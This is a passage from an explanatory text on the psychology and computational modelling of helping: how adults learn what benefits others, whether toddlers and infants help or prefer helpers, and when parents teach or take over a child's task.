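The models so far assume that the helper already knows what an action will do for the recipient. But people often have to find out by trying. Someone whose friend has just lost a parent may not know whether visits or meals help more, and even the better choice will sometimes go badly.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of models of how people and other animals learn from the results of their choices. The learner has an expectation of how good each option is and corrects it after every outcome:

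new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. The *learning rate* α is the share of that error that a person adds to their expectation. If α = 0, the expectation never changes, and if α = 1, the person expects the last outcome to repeat.

Suppose someone has a learning rate of 0.3 when playing for themselves and 0.2 when playing for a stranger. They start with an expectation of 0.5, and the option they try pays out (an outcome of 1) three times in a row:

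| Trial | Error, for self | New expectation, for self | Error, for stranger | New expectation, for stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

If the expected value of the alternative is still 0.5, softmax with β = 5 gives people an 84% chance of choosing the rewarded option for themselves and a 77% chance of choosing it for the stranger. But if the fourth trial pays nothing, the expectations fall to 0.58 for themselves and 0.60 for the stranger, so the higher learning rate now produces a slightly lower expectation. A high learning rate makes people react more to the latest outcome, which helps only if that outcome is a good guide to future ones.

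### Points for oneself, a stranger or nobody

In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016) scanned people's brains while they learned which symbols were more likely to pay out. The rewards went to the participant, to another person or to no one. The last condition controls for the possibility that seeing a win on the screen may be pleasant even when it is worth nothing.

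Participants learned to benefit the other person, but more slowly than they learned to benefit themselves. A model with a different learning rate for each recipient described their choices best. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region low in the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors only when participants were playing for the other person. More empathic people learned faster for others, and their activity in this region was more specific to learning for others.

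Gueguen and colleagues later tested whether this kind of learning depends on the region by giving a similar task to 28 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Their model had separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. Compared with both other groups, the ventromedial patients learned less from better-than-expected outcomes when playing for another person than when playing for no one. They also learned more from worse-than-expected outcomes when playing for the other person than when playing for themselves. This makes the task harder because even the better symbol is rewarded only 75% of the time, and someone who overreacts when it isn't rewarded will keep switching away from it. Damage to the subgenual region in particular disrupted learning for others, which fits the scans.

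In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021) gave the three-recipient task to 75 adults aged 18 to 36 and 77 aged 60 to 80. A model with one learning rate per recipient again explained their choices best. The younger adults had a higher learning rate for themselves than for the stranger. The older adults learned more slowly than the younger adults for themselves but at about the same rate for the stranger, so the gap between self and stranger was smaller.

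Cutler and colleagues conclude that learning to help others is preserved in old age. That is true of the learning rate, but older adults made worse choices overall, picking the better symbol 64% of the time compared with 80% for younger adults. This gap did not detectably depend on who received the points. Older adults' choices were also noisier, so a stranger would still have earned more from a younger player. Across both age groups, accuracy was 75% for oneself and 72% for the stranger, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the evidence of selfishness in these data comes mostly from the fitted parameters.

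### Slow learning and weak concern

The learning rate for others does not seem to measure how much people care about them. In Cutler and colleagues' study, younger adults learned no faster for a stranger than for nobody. If the learning rate measured caring, this would mean they gave the stranger's money no weight. But young adults in the handgrip experiment gave a stranger's credits a weight of nearly a half.

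The learning task measures something different because it requires no sacrifice. Choosing the better symbol for the stranger takes no more effort than choosing the worse one, so anyone with an altruism weight even slightly above zero should prefer the better one. As in the handgrip task, a low weight has the same effect as multiplying β by *w*, so weak concern should make choices noisier without slowing learning.

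In a short experiment the two can look the same. Compare someone who cares fully about the stranger but learns slowly (*w* = 1, α = 0.2) with someone who learns faster but cares less (*w* = 0.74, α = 0.3). With β = 5 and the alternative still at its starting value, their chances of choosing the rewarded option are:

| Rewards in a row | Slow learner | Less concerned learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 64% |
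| 3 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% |

After three rewards, the slow learner and the less concerned learner are impossible to tell apart. After ten, the slow learner chooses for the other person almost as they would for themselves, while the less concerned learner has levelled off. Long blocks therefore help separate the two explanations. Cutler and colleagues used blocks of 16 trials, but the outcomes were random, which makes the difference between the learning curves harder to see.

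Cutler and colleagues compared four models: one learning rate for everyone, one for oneself and another for everything else, one per recipient, and one per recipient with a separate level of noise for each. They showed with simulated players that they could tell these four apart. But none of the models combined a single learning rate with different noise for each recipient, which is what weak concern alone would produce. The fourth model lost, which is some evidence against different noise levels, although it had two more parameters than the winner and might have lost even if noise played a part. I would not rule out weak concern as an explanation based on this comparison.

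Brain studies also suggest that learning what helps is separable from being willing to help. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses an experiment in which Basile and colleagues removed that region in monkeys. The monkeys could no longer learn which new actions benefited others, but they still performed the helpful actions they had learned before.

Concern may still affect learning indirectly, since people pay more attention to things they care about. The link with empathy in the 2016 study is consistent with this. Cutler and colleagues also found that older adults who reported less empathy and guilt had lower learning rates for the stranger (a correlation of −0.33). In younger adults the correlation was 0.21 in the opposite direction and not statistically significant, so the link isn't dependable.

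### Learning to spare someone pain

The self-other gap changes when the outcome is pain. In *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), 96 young men chose between two symbols, one with a 30% chance of leading to a painful electric shock and the other with a 70% chance. In some blocks the shocks went to the participant, and in others to a man he had just met, who was really working for the researchers. Participants made slightly better choices for the other man than for themselves.

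Participants' learning rates did not differ between choices for themselves and choices for the other man. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap even a third the size of the one in the 2016 study. But β was higher for the other man, at about 5.5, than for themselves, at 4.7. With those values, someone who had learned the true odds would choose the safer symbol 90% of the time for him and 87% of the time for themselves.

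If the whole difference came from concern, the other man's pain would have a weight of 5.5 / 4.7, or about 1.2. That seems high for a near-stranger, though it fits the handgrip study, in which people worked as hard to spare someone else shocks as to spare themselves. But β also rises when people decide more carefully, and they might take more care over another person's pain because they would feel guilty about a mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it included only men.

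Lengersdorff and colleagues compared models in which only β differed between recipients with models in which only a learning rate did. They also warn against treating the learning rate as a measure of how quickly someone understands which symbol is better.

People can also use *model-free* learning, in which they repeat actions that worked and drop those that didn't, or *model-based* learning, in which they use their knowledge of how one thing leads to another. If a friend gets upset during a visit because of a phone call, a model-free learner will be less inclined to visit again, but a model-based learner will realise that the visit didn't cause the upset.

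*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a two-stage task. Each first choice usually led to one pair of boxes, but about 30% of the time it led to the other pair, and opening a box could cause a shock. A model-free learner tends to switch first choices after any shock. If the shock followed the less common route, a model-based learner should instead repeat the first choice, because it will probably lead to the other pair next time. The 36 participants used both kinds of learning, but leaned more towards the model-free kind when a stranger would get the shocks. This was mainly because they were quicker to switch after hurting the stranger than after hurting themselves, whereas indifference to the stranger would have made them slower to switch.

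People's behavior looks more selfish when money is at stake. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults played a game that rewarded planning and earned about 6% fewer points for a stranger than for themselves. They planned less for the stranger, and their model-free learning was also slower. People with a more prosocial SVO had a smaller gap in planning, but SVO had no detectable connection with the gap in model-free choice. Planning takes mental effort, so if people weigh that effort against the stranger's gain, SVO should be related to the gap in planning.

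### When one choice affects two people

In most of these tasks, each choice affects only one person. Outside the laboratory, a choice often affects both the chooser and someone else. For example, taking a better-paid job can leave a colleague with extra work. In *Neurocomputational basis of learning when choices simultaneously affect both oneself and others*, Rhoads, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked how people learn from these shared outcomes. People might simulate the other person to work out how that person would value each option. Or they might include both people's outcomes in their own valuation, so that a stranger's loss counts as one more drawback of an option.

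Three preregistered studies favoured integration over simulation. The choices covered cases where both people gained, both lost, or one gained while the other lost. Although people integrated the outcomes, their learning also depended on whose outcome had surprised them and whether the surprise was good or bad.

Integration can happen at different times, which matters for telling a learning rate from an altruism weight. Suppose an option always gives you 4 and takes 2 from a stranger, and you keep a single running value for it. After each trial, you correct that value by 0.3 of its distance from your outcome and 0.2 of its distance from the stranger's. (This is a simple illustration, not Rhoads and colleagues' own equation.) The value settles at 1.6, where the two corrections cancel out:

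0.3 × (4 − 1.6) + 0.2 × (−2 − 1.6) = 0

That is 60% of your gain plus 40% of the stranger's loss, so the stranger's outcomes count two thirds as much as yours, no matter how long you keep learning. The ratio of the learning rates therefore acts as an altruism weight. If you instead keep two running expectations, they settle at 4 and −2 whatever the learning rates are, and you apply *w* only when you choose.

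In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) designed a task that can distinguish these possibilities. One symbol usually earned the participant more money but gave another person a painful shock, which participants saw in prerecorded videos of her face. The other symbol usually earned less and gave a painless shock. Of the 79 people who did the task online, 29 mostly chose the symbol that usually gave the painless shock, 24 mostly chose the one that usually earned more, and 26 had no clear preference.

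After ten trials, the researchers sometimes announced that the money or the shocks would stop, then looked at the next choice. People who had been choosing for the money often switched when the money stopped, and people who had been avoiding the shocks often switched when the shocks stopped. Removing the outcome they cared less about made little difference. Someone who kept only a single running value for each symbol would have had no reason to switch, because that value doesn't record whether money or shocks produced it. People must therefore have kept at least partly separate expectations for the two outcomes. This is compatible with Rhoads and colleagues' result if people combine the outcomes when they choose.

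Fornari and colleagues' best model therefore had a separate parameter for how much a person weighed the money against the shocks. That parameter also predicted people's choices in a different task, where helping was costly. There is no reason to expect a learning rate alone to predict those choices, because the task involved no learning about symbols.

Even so, people's priorities affected what they learned. When asked how likely each symbol was to bring money or pain, both groups with a clear preference showed that they had learned something about both outcomes, but they distinguished the symbols better on the outcome that guided their choices. Considerate participants reported a difference between the symbols that was 18 percentage points larger for shocks than for money. For participants who preferred the lucrative symbol, the difference was 9 points larger for money than for shocks. Participants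 who chose the money therefore gave less weight to the other person's pain and also had a less accurate idea of how likely each choice was to cause it.

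## Do young children help in the way the models predict?

Nearly all the helpers so far have been adults, who have had decades to learn what other people want and what others expect of them. Toddlers have had little time to learn either. If they too help more when it does more good and takes less effort, the helping rule probably describes something that develops early.

Much of this research starts from *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006), in which 24 children aged 18 months watched a man they had just met run into small problems. In one he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, and in another he bumped into closed cabinet doors with his arms full of magazines. For ten seconds he looked only at the object. Then he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and finally he named the problem ("My marker!"). He never asked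 for help, and never praised or rewarded a child who gave it.

Each of the ten tasks had a control version in which nothing was wrong. In one, for example, the man threw the marker down on purpose and looked at it calmly. In the helping rule, this sets the benefit *B* to zero without changing the child's cost *C*, so a toddler who simply likes picking things up should do it in both versions.

In six of the ten tasks, the children did what the man needed significantly more often when he had a problem. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came before the man had looked at them. Three young chimpanzees also fetched things that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problem.

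The other four tasks are weak evidence that toddlers don't help, because only 12 children saw each version. In a task that each child did once, even if nobody acted in the control version, at least five of the 12 children in the other version would have had to help for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Knowing what someone wants and knowing what to do

Bridgers and Gweon explain the uneven results by dividing the helper's problem in two. *Goal inference* means working out what the other person wants. *Means inference* means working out what would achieve it, and whether the helper is able and allowed to do it. Each kind of problem in the experiment included at least one task that produced clear helping and one that didn't, which makes it possible to compare them:

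| Kind of problem | Clear helping | No clear helping | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Marker | Cap | The cap belonged to the man, so children may have been unsure whether they could touch it |
| Obstacle in the way | Closed cabinet | Chair with a bottle on the seat | Children had opened the cabinet before, but had never cleared the chair |
| Wrong result | Book that slips off a stack | Clips left off a board | The clips looked misplaced even in the control version, so children moved them in both |
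| Wrong method | Box with a flap | Box with a rake | Children had lifted the flap themselves, but had only watched someone use the rake |

Bridgers and Gweon acknowledge that these explanations are speculative. The tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody designed them for this comparison.

The helping rule can easily include a child's doubt about how to help. If *p* is the child's estimate of the chance that an action will work, the net value of helping becomes *p* × *w* × *B* − *C*. Suppose *w* × *B* is 3, the effort *C* is 1 and β is 2. A child who is 90% sure that the action will work will help 97% of the time, and a child who is 10% sure will help 20% of the time, although both care equally about the man.

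The same problem affects comparisons between different kinds of kindness. Younger children tend to fetch things for people more readily than they share or offer comfort, and some researchers have concluded that sharing and comforting demand more of them. But these studies usually measure fetching with out-of-reach objects, where it is obvious what the person wants and how to help. When an adult makes the need for sharing just as obvious by holding out a hand, children share more.

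Bridgers and Gweon describe a later experiment by Bridgers and colleagues that kept the goal the same and varied only the cause of the problem. Two- and three-year-olds learned that a toy's yellow button played music, that the red button on its other side did nothing, and that one of the toys was broken. An adult then pressed a button, heard no music and asked for help. If she had pressed the yellow button, children tended to bring her a different toy. If she had pressed the red one, they turned her toy over to show her the yellow button. The children had learned how the toys worked only minutes earlier, so by this age they can use very recent knowledge to work out a suitable way to help.

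### Do toddlers take cost into account?

Toddlers are less likely to help when they have to carry something heavy, according to research by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues that Bridgers and Gweon review. They become more willing as their motor skills improve. This fits the helping rule if effort is measured relative to the child's own ability, just as the handgrip experiments measured it as a share of each person's maximum.

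Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees*, found that infants and chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person even when it took effort. The rule allows for this if *w* × *B* is large enough.

Toddlers also seem to consider how much effort helping takes when they judge others. The two-year-olds in Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, judged a clumsy puppet who refused to help more favorably than a skilled one who refused. Suppose help is worth 10 to the recipient. If helping would take the skilled puppet 1 unit of effort, its refusal shows that its *w* is below 0.1. If helping would take the clumsy puppet 6 units, its refusal shows only that its *w* is below 0.6, so it might still care a good deal about the recipient.

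The recipient's effort also matters to young children. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16-month-olds watched two animated characters struggle to push boulders up a steep hill and a shallow one. One onlooker always helped on the steep hill, and another always on the shallow hill. Afterwards, 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the onlooker who had helped on the steep hill.

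Two further experiments used video calls and measured how long toddlers looked at each helper. The toddlers again looked longer at the steep-hill helper (13.8 seconds against 10.7). They had no clear preference when nobody was trying to climb and the onlookers pushed only the boulders, so they weren't just drawn to whoever did the harder work. When the hills were identical but one climber was weaker, they looked longer at the weaker climber's helper (14.2 seconds against 10.5).

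The helping rule makes it less clear that toddlers were estimating how much each helper cared. Suppose helping takes 2 units of effort on either hill, and saves the climber 8 units on the steep hill and 4 on the shallow one. Taken alone, helping on the steep hill shows that *w* is above 0.25, while helping on the shallow hill shows that it is above 0.5, so the shallow-hill helper looks more caring. The steep-hill helper looks better only if toddlers consider that each helper could have gone to either climber and should have chosen the one who would benefit more.

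A simpler explanation is that the toddlers realised the climber on the shallow hill would manage alone, because they had already seen that character climb something steeper. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues similarly note that in this kind of experiment, the recipient is also more likely to fail a harder task.

### Saving someone else effort

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested the role of the recipient's effort more directly in three experiments, each with 24 infants aged 12 months. Infants first watched a square clear a gap in a wall so that a circle could take a shorter path to a strawberry. The square then had a choice of two doors that were equally far from it. One opened a short path for the circle, and the other opened a longer one.

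Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so if they thought the square was trying to save the circle effort, they should have looked longer when it opened the less useful door. They looked for an average of 20.8 seconds in that case and 17.8 seconds when it opened the more useful door, a difference too small to be convincing. In the second experiment, the square sometimes moved an obstacle that wasn't in the circle's way. Infants looked about equally long whether or not the square had helped. This result is about nine times more probable if they had no expectation than if they had one.

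The 12-month-olds did understand what the circle wanted. In the third experiment, they looked for 17.3 seconds when the circle took a pointless detour, but for only 10.0 seconds when it went straight to the strawberry. So 12-month-olds expect characters to save themselves effort, but they showed no sign of expecting a helper to save someone else effort. Woo and colleagues' older toddlers showed no sign of this either. They looked equally long at both kinds of help, although they preferred the steep-hill helper afterwards.

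Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues then tested 64 three-year-olds, who could answer questions. A green creature called a kobo wanted an apple behind a wall, and rocks blocked both gaps in the wall, one near and one far. The children chose which rock to move out of the way. Later, they watched two other kobos move rocks and said which one had helped:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which rock should move, with one apple? | 59% |
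| Which rock should move, with an apple behind each gap? | 45% |
| Who helped, the kobo that cleared a short path or one that moved an irrelevant rock? | 61% |
| Who helped, the kobo that cleared a short path or one that blocked it? | 64% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The children could recognise help that saved effort, but didn't reliably choose the rock that would save the kobo more. Pointing to either rock took the same effort, so the helping rule predicts that any child with a positive *w* will choose the nearer gap. Softmax allows nearly random choices only if children hardly cared or barely noticed the difference in distance.

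There are several possible explanations. Three-year-olds may struggle to compare two things that haven't happened yet. They may also count anything that gets the kobo to an apple as helping and stop looking for a better option. The unrealistic setting may also have affected the results, because the children weren't on the screen themselves and some may have imagined they were standing closer to the far rock.

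The difference between recognising help and giving it is also smaller than it first appears. Children did almost as well at choosing a rock when there was one apple as at identifying the helper when the other kobo had moved an irrelevant rock. On that question, 33 of the 64 children first answered that both kobos had helped. The questions about who helped always came second, so practice may have improved those answers.

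Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues take the rock choices as evidence that children don't see helping as joint action, because partners with a shared goal would clear the shorter path. But they predicted the same choice from their own theory, that helping means increasing the recipient's utility. If children failed to choose that path because they couldn't compare the options, the result counts against neither theory.

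### Do babies prefer helpers?

The most famous claim about infants and helping is that infants prefer those who help others to those who hinder them. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet show in which a climber tried and failed to get up a hill. A helper pushed the climber up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, infants of both ages tended to reach for the helper.

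Damian Scarf and colleagues objected that infants might just have liked seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against another and concluded that it mattered whether the climber looked towards its goal. Without that cue, infants may not realise that the climber wants to reach the top, so they may not see the push as help.

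In a 2013 study, Hamlin, Tomer Ullman and colleagues connected these preferences to the same kind of Bayesian model as the maze model. Ten-month-olds saw a puppet choose one toy over another. One character then gave the puppet access to the toy it had chosen, and another gave it access to the other toy. Infants preferred the character who provided the chosen toy, but only if the characters had been present when the puppet made its choice.

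In the model, how strongly an act indicates a wish to help depends on what the character knows. Suppose a character who knows the puppet's favourite provides it 80% of the time if they want to help and 20% of the time if they want to hinder. If both motives seem equally likely beforehand, providing the favourite raises the probability that the character wants to help from 0.50 to 0.80. A character who doesn't know the favourite has to guess, so the same act is equally likely under either motive and the probability stays at 0.50.

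Other laboratories then had trouble finding infants' basic preference for helpers. Hamlin and Wynn had reported in 2011 that 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet who helped another open a box, but Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to replicate this in two attempts. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill show again, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and found that exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

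*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the hill show, 49.34% chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. If about half of the 567 infants saw each version, the margin of error for each figure would be roughly 6 percentage points, so the study would very likely have detected a preference near 75%.

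This is strong evidence against a sizeable preference in the hill show, but its implications for infants' judgments in general are less clear. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, who belong to the network that ran the study, say in their review *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) that the result could be due to the phenomenon itself, the particular method or something else, such as the pandemic. Infants might also tell helping from hindering without preferring the helper, as Pepe, Woo and colleagues point out in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*. The 14- and 15-month-olds in their study looked longer when a character who had hindered someone later helped the same individual, which suggests that the infants had noticed and remembered the difference.

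Hamlin and others have since found a preference for helpers using a different puppet show, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper. However, the preference became unreliable when one of the characters was slightly inconsistent. When four consistent acts came before a single exception, the planned analysis found a preference for the more helpful character, but two further analyses did not. When the exception came first, there was no evidence of a preference.

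A Bayesian observer should cope with this easily. If kind characters help 80% of the time and unkind ones 20%, four helpful acts and one unhelpful one, in any order, raise the probability that a character is kind from 0.50 to 0.98. Infants may have found five events per character too much to remember, but their preferences don't look like those of an observer who weighs all the evidence.

### Helping without a calculation

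In a 2012 study, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello investigated why toddlers help by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a person is emotionally aroused. Children were similarly aroused after helping an adult themselves and after seeing somebody else help, but their arousal was different when nobody helped. They therefore seemed to want the adult to get help, whether or not they provided it.

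This fits the helping rule, in which *B* counts the same whoever provides the benefit. It fits less well with the idea that children help for the warm glow of giving. But a child could also act on such a motive without comparing anything, by doing the first thing that might work whenever someone needs help.

Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014) looked for an even simpler mechanism in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*. They note that infants also help nonhuman characters, so empathy may not be the only source of helping. Their alternative is part of a broader theory that early development depends on learning to predict what one will sense and do, which Nagai (2019) sets out in *Predictive learning*.

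In this model, an infant learns from their own actions what usually happens next, then uses that knowledge to predict other people's actions. When an adult reaches for a marker, the infant predicts that the adult will soon be holding it. If the adult can't reach it, the prediction is wrong. The infant can reduce the error by bringing about the predicted result, for example by handing over the marker. The model doesn't require the infant to share the adult's frustration, which is how Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2015), in *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots*, distinguish it from models based on emotional contagion. It also doesn't require an altruism weight. A robot that helps in this way would show that the mechanism can work, but not that infants use it.

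Each account handles some of the findings better than others:

| Finding | Weighing costs and benefits | Wanting the person to get help | Reducing prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers help strangers without a reward | Yes, if *w* is large enough | Yes | Yes |
| They lift the flap but don't use the rake | Yes, if they doubt that they can use the rake | Yes, with the same doubt | Yes, because they learn from their own actions |
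| They are less willing to carry heavy things | Yes | Only if effort also matters | Only if effort also matters |
| Their arousal is similar whoever helps | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the error disappears either way |
| Three-year-olds don't reliably clear the shorter path | Only if they can't compare the paths | Yes, because either rock will do | Yes, if they predict the result but not the route |

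In 2016, Hepach and colleagues reported another result that is hard to explain with the simplest prediction-error model. Two-year-olds chose to fetch the object an adult needed rather than another object, even though returning either one would have put things back as they were. A child who only wanted to restore the expected state of the room would have had no reason to prefer one. The model can explain the choice if the child predicts what the adult is trying to do, but it must then include the goal inference that Bridgers and Gweon describe.

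A better test would have the child watch an adult who keeps failing. If the child expects the adult to succeed 90% of the time, a failure produces a prediction error of 0.9. Once repeated failures have lowered that expectation to 10%, another failure produces an error of 0.1. The prediction-error model therefore implies that the child should gradually stop helping, even if they still know exactly what to do, unless something else motivates them. The helping rule implies that the child should keep helping, because the adult still needs help as much as before.

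## When do people help, teach or let others learn?

The helping rule compares the recipient's gain, *B*, with the helper's cost, *C*. So far, *B* has nearly always meant what the recipient wants at that moment. That works for an adult who can't reach a marker and needs someone to hand it over, but a child who can't tie her shoes may be better off if nobody steps in, because failing is part of how she learns.

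A father and daughter are about to leave for school. If he ties her shoes, they leave five minutes earlier than if he lets her practise. But a morning of practice would make her faster, saving two minutes on each of the next ten days. Practice therefore takes five extra minutes today and saves 20 later, a net saving of 15 minutes. A father who thinks only about today will tie the shoes. He will do the same each morning for the same reason, so his daughter will never get any practice.

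Practice isn't worth it if the child will be wearing sandals from the day after tomorrow, because it would save too little time, or if it has less than a one in four chance of working, because a quarter of 20 minutes is five. To help her well, the father has to predict how she learns and what she will need later, which is much harder than seeing that she wants her shoes on.

### Choosing what to teach

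The father could also teach her, but nobody has time to teach a child everything. Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon modelled how people choose what to teach, first in *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach* (2016) and then in a larger study in 2020. In their model, the teacher chooses whatever gives the learner the highest expected utility, counting what the learner gains both from instruction and from exploring the rest alone.

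With two toys and time to teach only one, the rule is:

teach A if instruction(A) + exploration(B) > instruction(B) + exploration(A)

In other words, the teacher should choose the toy where instruction adds the most over exploring. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. A fun toy is worth 10 to a learner who can work it, and a dull one is worth 6. Instruction always succeeds and subtracts 1 from the learner's total. Exploring an easy toy subtracts 1 and succeeds 90% of the time, while exploring a hard toy subtracts 2 and succeeds half the time.

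| Toy | Utility with instruction | Utility from exploring | Gain from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull and easy | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Fun and easy | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Dull and hard | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fun and hard | 9 | 3 | 6 |

If two toys are equally fun, the teacher should teach the one that is harder to work out, and if they are equally hard, the one that is more fun. Fun matters only because the learner might never discover how a toy works. If exploring always succeeded, the learner would end up enjoying both toys, and the teacher should teach whichever took more effort to work out.

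*Young children have intuitions of great teachers* (Stanford News) describes how the team tested this with children aged 5 to 7. Each child explored two toys. Some toys played music, and others had an orb that lit up in different colours, which children generally find more interesting. Toys with more buttons and complicated combinations were harder to work out. The experimenter then said that a friend would need help learning to play with the toys and asked which one the child wanted to teach. Across six conditions, which varied the fun, the difficulty or both, children favoured teaching the harder toy and the more exciting toy, as the model predicts.

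Simpler rules explain only part of this. Always teaching the most enjoyable toy, or always the hardest, wouldn't give a child any reason to prefer the harder of two equally fun toys in the first case, or the more fun of two equally hard ones in the second. Children in the 2020 study also took account of difficulties they hadn't experienced, and considered either their own utility or the learner's, depending on the context, so they weren't just teaching whatever they had enjoyed or struggled with themselves.

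Contrary to the model's prediction, two of the older children left the harder toy for the learner to explore. They explained that they wanted to give the learner the chance to solve a challenging problem. The model can't account for this motive because it treats the effort of exploring only as a drawback. Gweon told Stanford News that researchers can't yet fully explain when people see that effort as a good thing.

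A teacher also has to find out what the learner already knows. In *Ask or Tell*, participants taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks and had to balance asking questions against giving instructions. The paper models this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker has to infer something they can't see, in this case what the student knows.

### When parents take over

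A parent watching a child struggle with a box faces a similar problem, because the child's skill is hidden. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models the parent as choosing every second whether to wait or take over. If the parent waits, the child succeeds with a probability the parent can only estimate. Success is worth *r*_success, which includes what the child learns and the child's pride in doing it alone. Each further attempt subtracts *r*_c for time and frustration. Taking over also completes the task but is worth less (*r*_takeover).

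The parent's belief about the child's skill consists of two numbers, α and β, and the estimated chance of success is α / (α + β). Each failure adds 1 to β. A parent who starts with α = 1 and β = 1 therefore puts the chance at 1/2, then 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. Calling this estimate *p*, the value of the situation is the better of two options:

*V* = the larger of *r*_takeover and −*r*_c + *p* × *r*_success + (1 − *p*) × *V*(after one more failure)

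The researchers solve this backwards, starting from a time so late that they assume the parent will take over. Since every failure lowers *p*, the solution comes down to a simple rule:

wait if *p* × (*r*_success − *r*_takeover) > *r*_c

The parent should let the child try again when the likely benefit of succeeding alone outweighs the cost of another attempt. For example, if success is worth 10, taking over is worth 5 and an attempt costs 1.5, the parent should wait as long as *p* is above 0.3. Changing one number at a time gives:

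| Parent | Takes over |
|---|---|
| Starts with *p* = 1/2 | After 2 failures |
| Starts more confident (α = 2, β = 1, so *p* = 2/3) | After 4 failures |
| Values independent success more (15) | After 5 failures |
| Is in a hurry (an attempt costs 3) | Immediately |

Shachnai and colleagues tested these predictions at a children's museum, where 60 children aged four and five put on hockey clothes with a parent beside them. Getting dressed took 11 steps, such as fastening a strap on a shinguard, and the researchers counted how many the parent did. Half of the parents had read a note saying that getting dressed teaches skills such as problem-solving, and the other half had read that it would help the child engage with the museum. The researchers had earlier timed 20 other children dressing on their own to measure how hard each step was.

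Parents took over more when the step was harder, when they thought their child was less capable, and when the note hadn't mentioned learning. Difficulty clearly affected how much parents took over if they doubted their child's ability, but had no detectable effect if they were confident in it. The model reproduced this pattern, but versions that left out either parents' beliefs or step difficulty did not.

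But parents rated their child's ability after the task, so some may have given a low rating because they had just done most of the dressing themselves. The researchers also excluded ten pairs because the child stopped midway, which may have removed some of the cases where waiting had the greatest downsides.

The fitted numbers are hard to believe. For a step that takes 20 seconds on average, the researchers assume that a parent who rates the child 5 out of 5 correctly puts the chance of success in any given second at 1 in 20. By the same formula, a parent who rates the child 3 puts it at 1 in 8,000. The fit also requires the note about learning to make independent success 21 times as valuable. The experiment is decent evidence that these factors influence parents, but not that parents' beliefs and values are nearly this extreme.

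### Needless help

In *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), Shachnai and Leonard report data from more than 400 American parents of preschool children. Parents' beliefs about their child's ability and the value of independent effort again predicted when they took over. Parents were often wrong about both, which led them to step in unnecessarily.

In the take-over model, such a mistake can make a parent take over too early. With the numbers above, a child with a 50% chance of success on each attempt needs two attempts on average, so waiting is worth 10 − 2 × 1.5 = 7, compared with 5 for taking over. A parent who thinks her chance is only 20% expects another attempt to gain 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 lost by waiting for it, and takes over at once. That parent never sees the child succeed, so nothing corrects the belief. Overestimating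 a child is easier to correct, because the parent waits and sees the failures.

Frequent intervention is not always a mistake. Parents with lower incomes consistently take over more, and Shachnai and Leonard are investigating whether different beliefs about the downsides of letting a child keep trying explain this. If another attempt would make a parent late for a shift, taking over may be the best choice in the model, even though the child loses some practice.

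Taking over may also make children less willing to try. In a 2021 experiment, Leonard and colleagues had four- and five-year-olds work on puzzles. An experimenter either finished the puzzles for them or taught them with hints and questions. The children then got a wooden box, not knowing it was impossible to open. Those whose puzzles the experimenter had finished gave up sooner than those who had been taught.

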